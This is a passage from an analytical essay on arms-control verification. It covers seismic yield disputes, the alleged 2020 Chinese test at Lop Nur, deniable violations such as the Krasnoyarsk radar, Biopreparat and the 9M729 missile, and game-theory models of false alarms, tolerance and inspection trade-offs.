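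American estimates of Soviet tests had this weakness. Averaging readings from many stations had left little random error, only about 10 kilotons for the largest tests, as Evernden and Marsh calculated. But the government applied the same correction to all the readings, and choosing 0.2 instead of 0.45 doubled the estimated yield. More stations would not have reduced an error in that correction. Similarly, the five tests that Sykes placed slightly above the limit are not five independent signs of a violation, because one small error in his formula would have raised all five estimates.

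Analysts can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but then they miss more violations. This was a practical problem because both countries tested close to the 150-kiloton limit. Sykes found a cluster of Soviet tests around 138 kilotons, so ordinary measurement error would have put the estimates for some legal tests above 150. If Washington had objected only to estimates above 190, it would have made few false accusations, but a 170-kiloton test would probably have gone unchallenged.

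The absence of an alarm is also evidence. In the example, 860 parties set off no alarm on the first check, and only five of them, or 0.6 percent, are cheating. That share is low only because the system usually catches cheaters. If it caught just 10 percent of them, the same as the share of innocent parties it wrongly flags, the absence of an alarm would leave the chance of cheating at 5 percent.

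The answer also depends on how likely an official thought cheating was before the alarm. An official who starts with a 1 percent suspicion should put the chance of cheating at about 8 percent after one alarm, and one who starts at 50 percent should put it at 90 percent. Both calculations are correct. Nobody can look up the true starting figure, because there are few comparable treaties and successful cheaters do not appear in the records. *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management* (Nelson, 2018) warns that the probabilities needed for such calculations are often missing or subjective in arms control. The calculation can still show where two officials disagree, but it cannot show whose initial suspicion was right.

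### How much verification is enough

Two US administrations used different names for verification that could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. The Carter administration called it "adequate", as its defence secretary, Harold Brown, explained for SALT II in 1979. Reagan's officials considered this standard too lax and demanded "effective" verification. But when Paul Nitze, an adviser to Reagan, defined "effective" for the Senate in 1988, he added only that the response should deny the other side any benefit from the violation.

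The two definitions are nearly the same, and both leave open which violations are significant and how much warning is enough. In practice, officials who asked for effective verification usually wanted more intrusive measures. The Reagan administration pressed for CORRTEX at Soviet test sites even though seismology could measure large tests at Shagan River about as well.

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues in *The Politics of Verification* (1999) that the standard is political. People who disagree about a rival's intentions, or about the value of cooperating with it, will accept different risks, and better instruments will not make them agree. The failed negotiations over a complete test ban in 1963 support her argument. The United States wanted on-site inspections to check whether unexplained tremors in the Soviet Union were earthquakes or nuclear tests. It had once asked for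 20 a year but had come down to seven by February 1963. Khrushchev offered two or three. The two sides never agreed on a number and settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

Kennedy and Khrushchev each presented as a minimum a number of inspections that largely reflected his judgment of what his own side would tolerate. No scientific finding showed that seven inspections would be sufficient and three useless. Kennedy needed a number that two-thirds of the Senate might accept. Khrushchev regarded inspections as a cover for spying and believed that American representatives had led him to expect agreement on three.

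The number of inspections did matter, though. Suppose that 50 unexplained tremors occur in a year and that five of them are secret tests. If inspectors choose sites at random, three visits have a 28 percent chance of reaching at least one test, and seven have a 55 percent chance. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. In this invented example, the four extra visits nearly double the chance of reaching a test, but whether 28 percent is enough to deter a cheater, or 55 percent enough to reassure a senator, depends on what each side stands to lose.

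Technical evidence also limits what anyone can reasonably claim. The United States lowered its demand from 20 inspections partly because research had shown that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for tests. In the threshold case, a government could reasonably worry about a 10 percent excess or dismiss it as trivial, but it could not reasonably keep claiming that the Soviet Union had tested at 350 kilotons once several independent methods pointed to less than half of that. By 1987 the US government was moving towards the seismologists' correction. Gallagher's argument is strongest when the remaining uncertainty is small enough that people can agree on the measurements and still disagree about whether they are sufficient. The Brookings commentary *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age* treats accepting such uncertainty as a strategic judgment and warns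 that trying to eliminate it can create false precision.

### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

Everyone knew that the Soviet tests were nuclear explosions and the argument was about their size, but it is unclear whether China's alleged weapon test on 22 June 2020 was a nuclear explosion at all. US under secretary of state Thomas DiNanno made the accusation in Geneva on 6 February 2026. According to the text of his speech in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), he also said that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and had hidden its testing by decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock.

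The CTBTO (2026), the test-ban organisation in Vienna, replied the same day that it had found no matching event and that its network's detection limit was about 500 tonnes of TNT equivalent. On 11 February China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, said the finding fully demonstrated that the accusation was groundless. He accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' account of his interview, *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026).

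Li concluded more than the finding supported, because a network that can identify explosions of 500 tonnes and above could miss a smaller one. The CTBTO had contributed to the confusion by overstating what its network could detect. In October 2025 it said that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" (CTBTO, 2025).

On 17 February, US Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw gave more details. He said that a station at Makanchi, Kazakhstan, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event near Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, at 9:18 GMT. He described a single explosion and said that the data fit neither an earthquake nor the series of blasts that miners use (Hudson Institute transcript, *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw*, 2026). He had also examined data that he did not release.

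On the same day, the CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its network had detected something at that time, but described two very small events 12 seconds apart. Its published coordinates for them are about 60 kilometres apart, although location estimates for such weak signals can be rough. It said that both events were far below the 500-tonne level and that these data alone did not allow it to assess their cause with confidence.

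Outside experts have not been able to confirm or rule out the alleged test. The seismologist Ben Dando told NPR (2026) that the signal was weak, that only one station had recorded it, and that a natural event remained possible. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found that satellite images neither supported nor disproved the accusation. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) lists the remaining possibilities: the event was too weak for the network to detect, the network's analysts missed it, or there was no event.

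The magnitude does not establish the yield either. The Shagan River formula gives about six tonnes for an ordinary underground test of magnitude 2.75. But Sykes estimated that a fully decoupled one-kiloton explosion in a salt cavity would have a magnitude of only 2.61, and on that basis 2.75 would correspond to about 1.5 kilotons. Both yields are rough, because neither relationship was made for Lop Nur and the first comes from much larger explosions. New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* notes that Yeaw himself called the yield unclear. The United States holds that the test ban forbids even the smallest nuclear explosion, so the yield matters less for compliance here than it did under the threshold treaty, but an earthquake would not be a violation.

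The United States may have better evidence than it has published. The Polish research institute PISM (2026) infers high confidence because authorised members of Congress have not disputed intelligence assessments from the Biden administration. This is weak support, since the members may have other reasons for staying silent and outsiders cannot examine the assessments. TWZ pointed out that the State Department's April 2025 compliance report did not mention such a test. The public evidence indicates that a small seismic event probably occurred near Lop Nur. It does not support China's claim that the accusation is baseless, or Yeaw's near-certainty that the event was an explosion.

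The test-ban treaty provides for on-site inspections that might help in such a case, but only once it is in force, and by 2026 nearly six years had passed since the event. Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* reports that the United States, which is trying to improve its instruments, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel on 30 September 2026 to collect data on decoupled explosions. Scientists who apply the results to Lop Nur will again have to correct for the difference between the rock there and the rock in Nevada.

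## Violations that can be denied

Better instruments might eventually establish what happened near Lop Nur. In other disputes, one government already knows that its rival has cheated but cannot prove it in public, so the rival can still deny it. The rival's innocent explanation will convince some audiences more than others.

### Four audiences for a denial

The rival government is the hardest to deceive, because it may have intercepted a telephone call or recruited an official. But if it publishes the call, the other side learns which line to stop using, and if it publishes a document that only a dozen people have read, investigators can trace the person who copied it. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* that fear of exposing intelligence sources often deters states from disclosing violations. A false denial can therefore last for years even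 though both governments know it is false.

The violator's own public may hear little except the denial. *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. 'Song, Dance'*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that when President Reagan was about to send Congress a list of alleged Soviet violations, the Soviet news agency Tass called the charges an "anti-Soviet song and dance".

A government can brief its allies in secret, but they have to trust it. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its partners of using chemical and biological weapons, known as "yellow rain", in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* that the administration failed to build support for the charge and that many allies concluded they could not rely on American evidence. He adds that some governments find it more convenient to argue about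 evidence than to join in punishing a violator. Even an unconvincing denial can give these governments an excuse to do nothing.

Other states usually see only the public evidence, and they may have little at stake. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance, while East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's.

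### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty of 1972 restricted radars as well as interceptor missiles, because a nationwide missile defence needs large radars that take years to build. Article VI(b), as quoted in internal State Department papers, allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was more than 465 miles from the nearest border and pointed across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989).

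Soviet officials said the radar would track objects in space. The treaty did not confine space-tracking radars to the border, so the station would have been legal if that were its purpose. Satellite photographs showed where the radar was and which way it faced, but not what its operators would use it for.

Neither government's experts believed the Soviet account. In June 1986 the CIA concluded that the radar would close a gap in the Soviet early-warning network, and that the builders had chosen the inland site to save money and be near transport. That December Vitaly Katayev, who worked for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in an internal note that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inland, and that Soviet officials had given the Americans many explanations about space tracking, which the Americans disputed. The National Security Archive has published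 a translation of the note.

The secrecy also helped the accuser make the violation look worse. American officials stressed in public that the radar could help manage a missile defence, which would have been more dangerous than an early-warning radar in the wrong place. The CIA's less alarming explanation stayed secret until 2000 (Hoffman, 2010, *The Glasnost tours*).

In September 1987 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov brought members of Congress, journalists and an American scientist to the site, where they took more than 1,000 photographs. The following month Gorbachev announced a one-year halt to construction, but the United States demanded that the Soviet Union dismantle the station and refused to conclude another strategic arms agreement until it did. At a private lunch in August 1988 the Soviet official Viktor Karpov conceded that the radar was in the wrong place and offered to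 remove everything except its space-tracking functions, according to the U.S. State Department's *277. Editorial Note*. The United States rejected such compromises.

In October 1989, six years after the discovery, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty". He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman doubts this, because in November 1987 Shevardnadze had signed a paper proposing to seek American concessions in exchange for action on the radar. Shevardnadze also said the admission gave Moscow the right to demand answers about American radars in Greenland and England. The Soviet Union then dismantled the station, which had never operated.

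### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and possession of biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The convention does not provide for inspections, but a member can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

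The Soviet Union ran a large weapons programme while it was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that presented itself as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. It did produce some medicines and vaccines, which made its cover story credible.

In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, which had a military biological laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised its suspicions publicly in 1980, and in January 1984 the Reagan administration declared that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention (Reagan Library 1984). But the administration combined this accusation with its claims about yellow rain, and independent scientists argued that the yellow spots offered as evidence were bee droppings. Some respected American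 scientists also found the contaminated-meat explanation plausible. The administration was right that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme, but its weaker claims made the whole case easier to dismiss.

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. The British and American governments protested privately in 1990, partly because they worried that a public scandal would weaken Gorbachev. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991, but their hosts still described the work as defensive. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, twelve years after the first public accusation. In 1994 American and Russian researchers showed that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the military laboratory.

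Yeltsin's admission did not settle whether the programme had ended. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to exchange visits, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and Western experts never inspected Russia's military biological laboratories. The United States still accuses Russia of maintaining an offensive programme, and Russia denies it.

### Russia's 9M729 missile

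The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It allowed missiles with the same ranges to be launched from ships and aircraft, and it let the parties test them from a fixed launcher on land. Its on-site inspections ended in 2001.

In 2018 the US director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, said that Russia had used the testing exception to hide a banned missile. By his account, Russia first fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well beyond 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher over shorter distances. The first set of tests could pass for work on a naval missile and the second for work on a short-range missile. Together they were a violation only if Russia had used the same missile in both, and the United States published no data that would let outsiders check this.

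The United States raised the matter privately with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in 2014, without naming the missile. American officials said they had given Russia the test dates and locations. Russia replied that the charge was too vague to answer. After the United States named the 9M729 in late 2017, Russia acknowledged that the missile existed but said its maximum range was 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed the missile's launch canister to foreign military attachés, but a display on the ground cannot show how far a missile flies.

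Allies were easier to persuade than the general public. The Dutch government said in November 2018 that its own intelligence confirmed the violation, and NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the American finding the following month.

Russia answered with its own charges, the most serious of which concerned the Mk 41 launchers at an American missile-defence site in Romania. US warships use launchers of this type to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, so Russia argued that putting them on land broke the treaty. The United States replied that the Romanian launchers could fire only defensive interceptors because they lacked the software and other equipment needed for Tomahawks. The dispute was partly about wording, since the parties disagreed about what made a launcher on land illegal, and partly about evidence, since Russia could not inspect the site.

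The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty on 2 August 2019, six years after it first complained privately to Russia. Sixteen days later it fired a Tomahawk from a Mk 41 launcher on land. The test showed that Russia's concern about this type of launcher was technically reasonable, but not that the launchers in Romania could have fired a Tomahawk. Russia never admitted a violation. In 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had fired 9M729 missiles at their country and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If they are right, the range of 480 kilometres that Russia had given for the missile was false.

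### The 2015 commitment on commercial hacking

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for the commercial benefit of its companies. The commitment was political rather than legally binding, and it did not cover spying for national security.

Whether a breach had occurred therefore depended on who had directed the hackers and why, and the traces hackers leave in a network rarely show either. China could say that the hackers were ordinary criminals, and governments may one day say that AI agents acted without orders. Even proof of official involvement might not establish a breach, because a stolen jet engine design is useful to an air force as well as to a company that makes airliners.

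The evidence on compliance was mixed. Within weeks of the 2015 commitment, the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government were still trying to break into American technology and pharmaceutical companies. FireEye, another security company, reported in June 2016 that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen sharply. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, so the commitment could not have started it. American indictments and a reorganisation of China's armed forces may have contributed, and some hackers may have become harder to detect.

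In December 2018 US prosecutors charged two Chinese men with hacking dozens of companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security. American and British officials said that China had broken its commitments. China denied it, and the two men have not stood trial. In 2021 an American jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of the same ministry, of trying to steal aircraft engine technology. But his case was mainly about recruiting a company's employee, and the 2015 commitment covered only hacking. The US and China never settled whether China had kept that commitment.

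### Where an innocent account is available

Biopreparat could claim to make medicines because much of the equipment that makes medicines can also make biological weapons. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use two variables to explain how such overlaps affect arms control. The first is distinguishability, or how easily others can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how a country develops and deploys it, and how quickly a civilian version could become a weapon. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

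Low distinguishability makes an innocent explanation believable and increases the need for inspections. But inspections are riskier for the country that accepts them when integration is high, because inspectors may learn military or commercial secrets unrelated to the agreement.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range ballistic missiles since about 1970: few obstacles to an agreement | Warships and combat aircraft: agreements possible with little or restricted inspection |
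| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements need intrusive inspections, which states can accept | Satellites since about 1970, modern biotechnology, cyber weapons: very few agreements |

A technology can move from one group to another. In 1964 the United States would not accept a freeze on ballistic missiles without inspections, partly because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles stood in underground silos, while Soviet space rockets still flew from well-known launch centres. The Soviet Union could no longer plausibly claim that a missile in a silo was for space exploration, and the United States dropped its demand for inspections in the SALT talks. Satellites moved in the opposite direction as they took on more uses. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also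 sabotage it, and the Soviet Union repeatedly asked the United States to treat the Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon.

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 military technologies, several of them in more than one period. Five of their cases combined low distinguishability with high integration, and only one of the five had an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention. They expect AI to fall into this group.

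The theory fits the biological and cyber cases well. It explains less about the 9M729, which has no civilian use. Russia could deny that violation because the treaty permitted some missiles and banned others that looked much the same from outside. The legal and illegal missiles differed in range, which observers could measure only during a flight. The Krasnoyarsk dispute was also about the purpose of a military installation. A state can therefore deny a violation even when everyone recognises the equipment as military, if the equipment's legality depends on something that others cannot easily observe.

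### Iklé's question

In a 1961 article, Fred Iklé, who later directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked what would happen after a state detected a violation. He argued that a government would not fear detection if it expected to avoid, discourage or absorb the response. In an earlier study for the research organisation RAND, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he considered four possible consequences: a reaction from world opinion, a political reaction from the injured country, military measures to restore the earlier balance, and measures that go further.

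Iklé expected little from world opinion because people soon forget violations. He also thought that merely restoring the balance would be a weak deterrent, because a violator would gain if undetected and be no worse off than before if caught.

Suppose successful cheating is worth 100 points to a state, and its rival has a 90 percent chance of detecting it. If the rival only restores the balance, the state expects to gain 10 points and has nothing to lose. A penalty of just over 11 points would remove this advantage, because a 90 percent chance of losing 11.1 points cancels a 10 percent chance of gaining 100. Now suppose a plausible denial prevents any response to two-thirds of detected violations, so the chance of a penalty falls to 30 percent. The penalty would then have to exceed 233 points to have the same effect. Better monitoring cannot fully offset this. Even if detection were certain,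 the chance of a penalty would be only 33 percent, and the penalty would still have to exceed 200 points.

Penalties also burden the country that imposes them. Iklé wrote that it must be willing to spend more on defence and to risk a faster arms race. Governments often disagree about whether to accept these burdens. In July 1988, five years after the discovery of the Krasnoyarsk radar, American agencies voted only three to two to recommend that Reagan declare a "material breach", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Accuse Soviets of ABM Breach, Reagan Urged* (1988). Such a declaration would have given the United States legal grounds to abandon the treaty. Reagan wrote in his diary in January 1989 that he had no time left to make the change, as the U.S. State Department's *294. Editorial Note* shows.

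The American response to the radar still worked better than the response to the 9M729. Gorbachev wanted a new strategic arms agreement, and the radar was an obstacle to it. In 2019, Russia had much less to gain from saving the INF Treaty. After the treaty ended, the United States could develop similar missiles. Doing so could restore a balance but gave Russia little reason to return to compliance. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) suggests asking about such differences in stakes and resolve when examining past violations.

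### Why a state that knows may keep quiet

Some governments that detect a violation help to hide it. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, identify two reasons other than protecting sources. Publicity can alert the violator's neighbours to a threat and lead them to arm themselves as well. It can also make states believe that cheating is common and that they would face little punishment for cheating too.

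In their formal model, one state may violate a rule, a second decides whether to follow its example, and a third, the enforcer, knows what the first has done and chooses whether to tell the second. The enforcer should publicise a violation if pressure can reverse it or if the second state would comply anyway, and hide it if pressure would fail and the news would lead the second state to cheat.

Uncertainty can keep the second state from arming, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the state gains 10 points for each of the two countries, itself and its neighbour, that has no nuclear weapons. It gains 6 points from having its own weapons, and another 8 if its neighbour has them too. If the neighbour is unarmed, the state does better by complying (20 points against 16). If it knows the neighbour is armed, it does better by arming (14 against 10). When it is unsure, it should comply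 if it thinks the chance that its neighbour is armed is below 50 percent.

American officials reasoned about Israel in much the same way. By 1969 they believed that Israel had a nuclear weapon and that they could not make Israel give it up. They feared that if this became known, Arab states would seek their own weapons or Soviet protection, and countries elsewhere would refuse to join the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". The Nixon administration agreed to leave the programme alone if Israel neither tested nor declared a weapon.

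Carnegie and Carson examined 13 cases of secret nuclear work and found that the United States hid what it knew in five: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990. In all five, officials thought pressure would fail and that other states might react by seeking weapons. In the other eight, at least one of these conditions was absent, and the United States shared its information.

The pattern supports their explanation of American behaviour, but it does not show that silence preserved the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The New York Times reported in 1970 that American officials assumed Israel had the bomb or its parts, and the treaty survived. Official silence may still have helped by letting Arab governments avoid a response, but nobody can observe what an open announcement would have done. Of the five countries, only Iraq was a member of the treaty. The other four were outside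 it while they developed their weapons, so they were defying a wider norm against proliferation rather than breaking a promise.

Iraq is also the strongest evidence against staying silent about violations. The international community discovered how far Iraq's programme had advanced only after the 1991 Gulf War. Carnegie and Carson suggest that fears about hidden violations helped bring about the stronger inspection powers that followed. They recognise that concealment can weaken an agreement over time. Once states know that an enforcer hides some violations, they are less reassured when it reports none. In the example above, a country that learned of this concealment might raise its estimate from 30 percent to 60 percent and arm itself against a neighbour that had not violated the agreement.

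Public silence is less harmful when it accompanies private pressure. In the 1970s the United States threatened to withhold military aid and nuclear loans from South Korea, while officials leaked only some of what they knew. South Korea suspended its weapons programme in 1976. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* reports that before Reagan took office the Soviet Union had either adequately explained or stopped the practices that Washington challenged in the two countries' private consultative commission. However, South Korea depended on American protection, and a less dependent violator can ignore a private complaint, as Russia did after 2013. If other states stay silent and apply no pressure, the violator keeps its gains and, by Iklé's reasoning, has no reason to stop.

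The argument for silence is also weaker in a treaty between two states, because each already knows what it has detected and no third member might follow a bad example. Britain and the United States had other reasons to keep quiet about Biopreparat, including their wish to protect Gorbachev. While they kept quiet, the Soviet Union continued to describe the programme as defensive.

A government can also share its evidence without publishing it. Carnegie and Carson argue that international organisations with reliable confidentiality rules can receive sensitive intelligence and act on it without releasing it widely. This protects sources better than a public accusation, but the organisation's other members have to accept a finding without seeing all the evidence behind it.

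## When agreements survive unclear compliance

A government that suspects or knows of a violation still has to decide whether to end the agreement. The United States stayed in the ABM Treaty throughout the six-year dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, while the Leap Day understanding collapsed within days of a single rocket launch. Game theory can partly explain this difference by showing how the temptation to cheat, the quality of the evidence and the value of the agreement interact.

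### A game with false alarms

Suppose two states have agreed to limit a weapon, and in every round each secretly complies or cheats. If both comply, each gets 3 points. A state that cheats while the other complies gets 5. Monitoring then either raises an alarm or doesn't, and both states see the result. An alarm permanently ends the agreement, after which both states arm and get 1 point per round. Each state values a point in the next round at 0.9 of a point now (economists call this the discount factor), so collapse is worth 10 points in total to each state (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on).

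Alarms are not fully reliable. Let p be the chance of an alarm in a round when both states comply, and q the chance when one of them cheats. If both always comply, the agreement is worth V points to each state:

V = 3 + 0.9 × [(1 − p) × V + p × 10]

Solving this gives V = 10 + 2 / (0.1 + 0.9p).

A state that cheats for one round gains 2 points immediately. It also raises the chance of an alarm from p to q, and an alarm costs it the difference between the value of the agreement and the value of collapse. Cheating does not pay if

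2 ≤ 0.9 × (q − p) × (V − 10)

A state that cannot gain by cheating once cannot gain by cheating repeatedly either, so this condition is enough.

The game simplifies a model of business cartels from Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). Firms in the cartel can see the market price but not how much the others produce. The price falls when a firm overproduces, but also when demand is weak. Whenever it drops below an agreed level, all the firms compete for a fixed period and then cooperate again. In equilibrium no firm cheats, so every firm knows that a low price reflects weak demand. The firms punish one another anyway, because overproducing would become profitable if they ignored low prices.

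*Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman, 1989) models what keeps a treaty going when no outside authority enforces it. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) adds uncertainty about what the other side wants. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies similar reasoning to two governments developing AI. Both prefer mutual restraint, but without monitoring, each would do better by pressing ahead.

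The table shows three versions of the game. Its last column gives the right-hand side of the condition, which must be at least 2 for the agreement to hold.

| Version | Alarm rate when both comply | Alarm rate when one cheats | Value if both comply | Largest gain from cheating that the agreement deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear rule, every alarm ends the agreement | 0.1 | 0.8 | 20.5 | 6.6: holds |
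| Blurred rule, every alarm ends the agreement | 0.4 | 0.5 | 14.3 | 0.4: fails |
| Clear rule, only clear cases end the agreement | 0.02 | 0.4 | 26.9 | 5.8: holds |

### Why tolerance can help and blurred rules hurt

If the rule is clear and the two states respond to every alarm, the agreement easily deters cheating, but it ends after ten rounds on average even if nobody cheats. If they respond only to clear cases, they miss more than half of all cheating in any one round, but false alarms end the agreement only after 50 rounds on average. An agreement expected to last longer is worth more, so each state has more to lose by cheating, which largely makes up for the lower chance of getting caught.

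Tolerance works here because the gain from cheating is well below what either policy can deter. If cheating brought a gain of 6 points instead of 2, ending the agreement after every alarm would still deter it, but responding only to clear cases would not. The states can also require too much proof. Suppose their standard is so strict that they never act on a false alarm but catch a cheater only 10 percent of the time. The agreement would be worth 30 points if both complied, but it would deter only gains of up to 1.8 points. Because cheating brings 2 points, both would cheat.

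They can also make the response milder, as Green and Porter's firms do when they compete for a while and then resume cooperation. With the clear rule and a response to every alarm, suspending the agreement for two rounds is just enough to deter cheating, and it raises the value from 20.5 to 27.1 points. Responding only to clear cases requires a four-round suspension but raises the value to 28.8. Occasional long suspensions therefore work better in this game than frequent short ones. The economist David Pearce gives the general reason in a passage reproduced in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), which is that punishing a wider range of outcomes more mildly usually distinguishes less well between good and bad conduct.

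Under a blurred rule, conduct that one state considers legal often looks like a breach to the other, so alarms are frequent and the agreement is unlikely to last. The more serious problem is that cheating adds little to the risk of an alarm. Even if the agreement were as valuable as it is under the clear rule, a difference of only 0.1 between the alarm rates for cheating and compliance would deter cheating only when the gain is no more than about 0.9 points. Defining the disputed term could help, because it would lower the alarm rate for states that comply and could raise it for those that cheat.

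A detection rate therefore reveals little by itself. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, points out that a government could catch every violation by always declaring that one had occurred. In the game, the alarm rate would then be 1 whether or not the other side had complied, so the agreement would not deter violations.

O'Neill also shows why uncertainty after an alarm can be a good sign. In his main example, an old monitoring system flags 30 percent of violators and 20 percent of states that comply, while a new one flags 76 percent and 10 percent. The inspected state knows about the improvement, so its chance of cheating falls from 53 to 12 percent. Because cheating is now so rare, the chance that an alarm indicates a real violation also falls, from 63 to 50 percent. The observing state is therefore less certain after an alarm, but it is better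 off overall.

Reagan's officials wanted verification that left as little ambiguity as possible. O'Neill thought that opponents of arms control could use this demand to block worthwhile agreements, and his example shows that it can also favour the wrong monitoring system. But in another of his examples, a better system raises cheating from 12.5 to 14.3 percent, because the observer becomes more cautious about accusing.

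### What the game leaves out

An agreement that meets the condition can hold, but it may still fail. If each state expects the other to cheat, neither has a reason to comply, however good the monitoring is.

The numbers are invented, and the results depend on them. With a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9, the clear rule with a response to every alarm would deter only violations that gain at most 1.3 points, so it would fail. A leader who expects to lose office soon may care about the future that little.

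Both governments in the game see the same alarm. The firms in Green and Porter's model also need a shared signal so that they can all stop cooperating at once. In arms control, however, the evidence is often secret, so a response can look like an unprovoked breach to anyone who has not seen the evidence.

In the game, cheating is also all or nothing and always brings the same gain, whereas real violations range from a late notification to a hidden weapons programme. A real government can leave an agreement for reasons unrelated to any alarm. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

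### Why states do not simply inspect more

More inspections could make alarms more reliable, but they can also expose unrelated secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control.

In their model one state may secretly arm and another monitors it. The monitoring state relies on its own intelligence unless the first state opens itself to inspection. When it relies on its own intelligence, an agreement is possible if

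δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

Here δ is the discount factor, λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in one round, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states together gain from having the agreement, G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than after getting caught, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the most the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is its temptation to cheat. As λ or G rises, the temptation usually grows faster than the expected loss, so monitoring has to be better.

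Inspections raise τ, but they must not give the monitoring state such a military advantage that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of openness works, because any inspections intrusive enough to deter cheating are also too dangerous to accept. In this model, if inspections revealed nothing of military value, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

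Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of negotiations, including those with Iraq. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Even so, it obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of the organisation that concealed the weapons programmes and protected him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether particular inspections would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Saddam was hiding weapons.

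By the late 1990s, Iraq was raising suspicion for a reason unrelated to weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The recordings support their account of Saddam's motives, but it is less certain that the war would have been avoided, because a government that wanted to remove him might have found another reason to reject an agreement.

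Their second example is the period between the world wars, when the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. The British Admiralty accepted that a ship might slightly exceed its permitted tonnage unnoticed, because a large excess would be easy to detect. Aircraft factories and conscripts could switch quickly between civilian and military roles, and checking them would have required inspections. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how little war material it had. If France had learned this, it might have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

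The third set comes from the Cold War. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that inspectors under an INF treaty could go anywhere at any time, but later concluded that it could not accept such inspections at its own sites. Meanwhile, Soviet leaders decided that their generals' secrecy mostly protected waste and incompetence. The two sides eventually agreed on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, and the United States accepted that risk.

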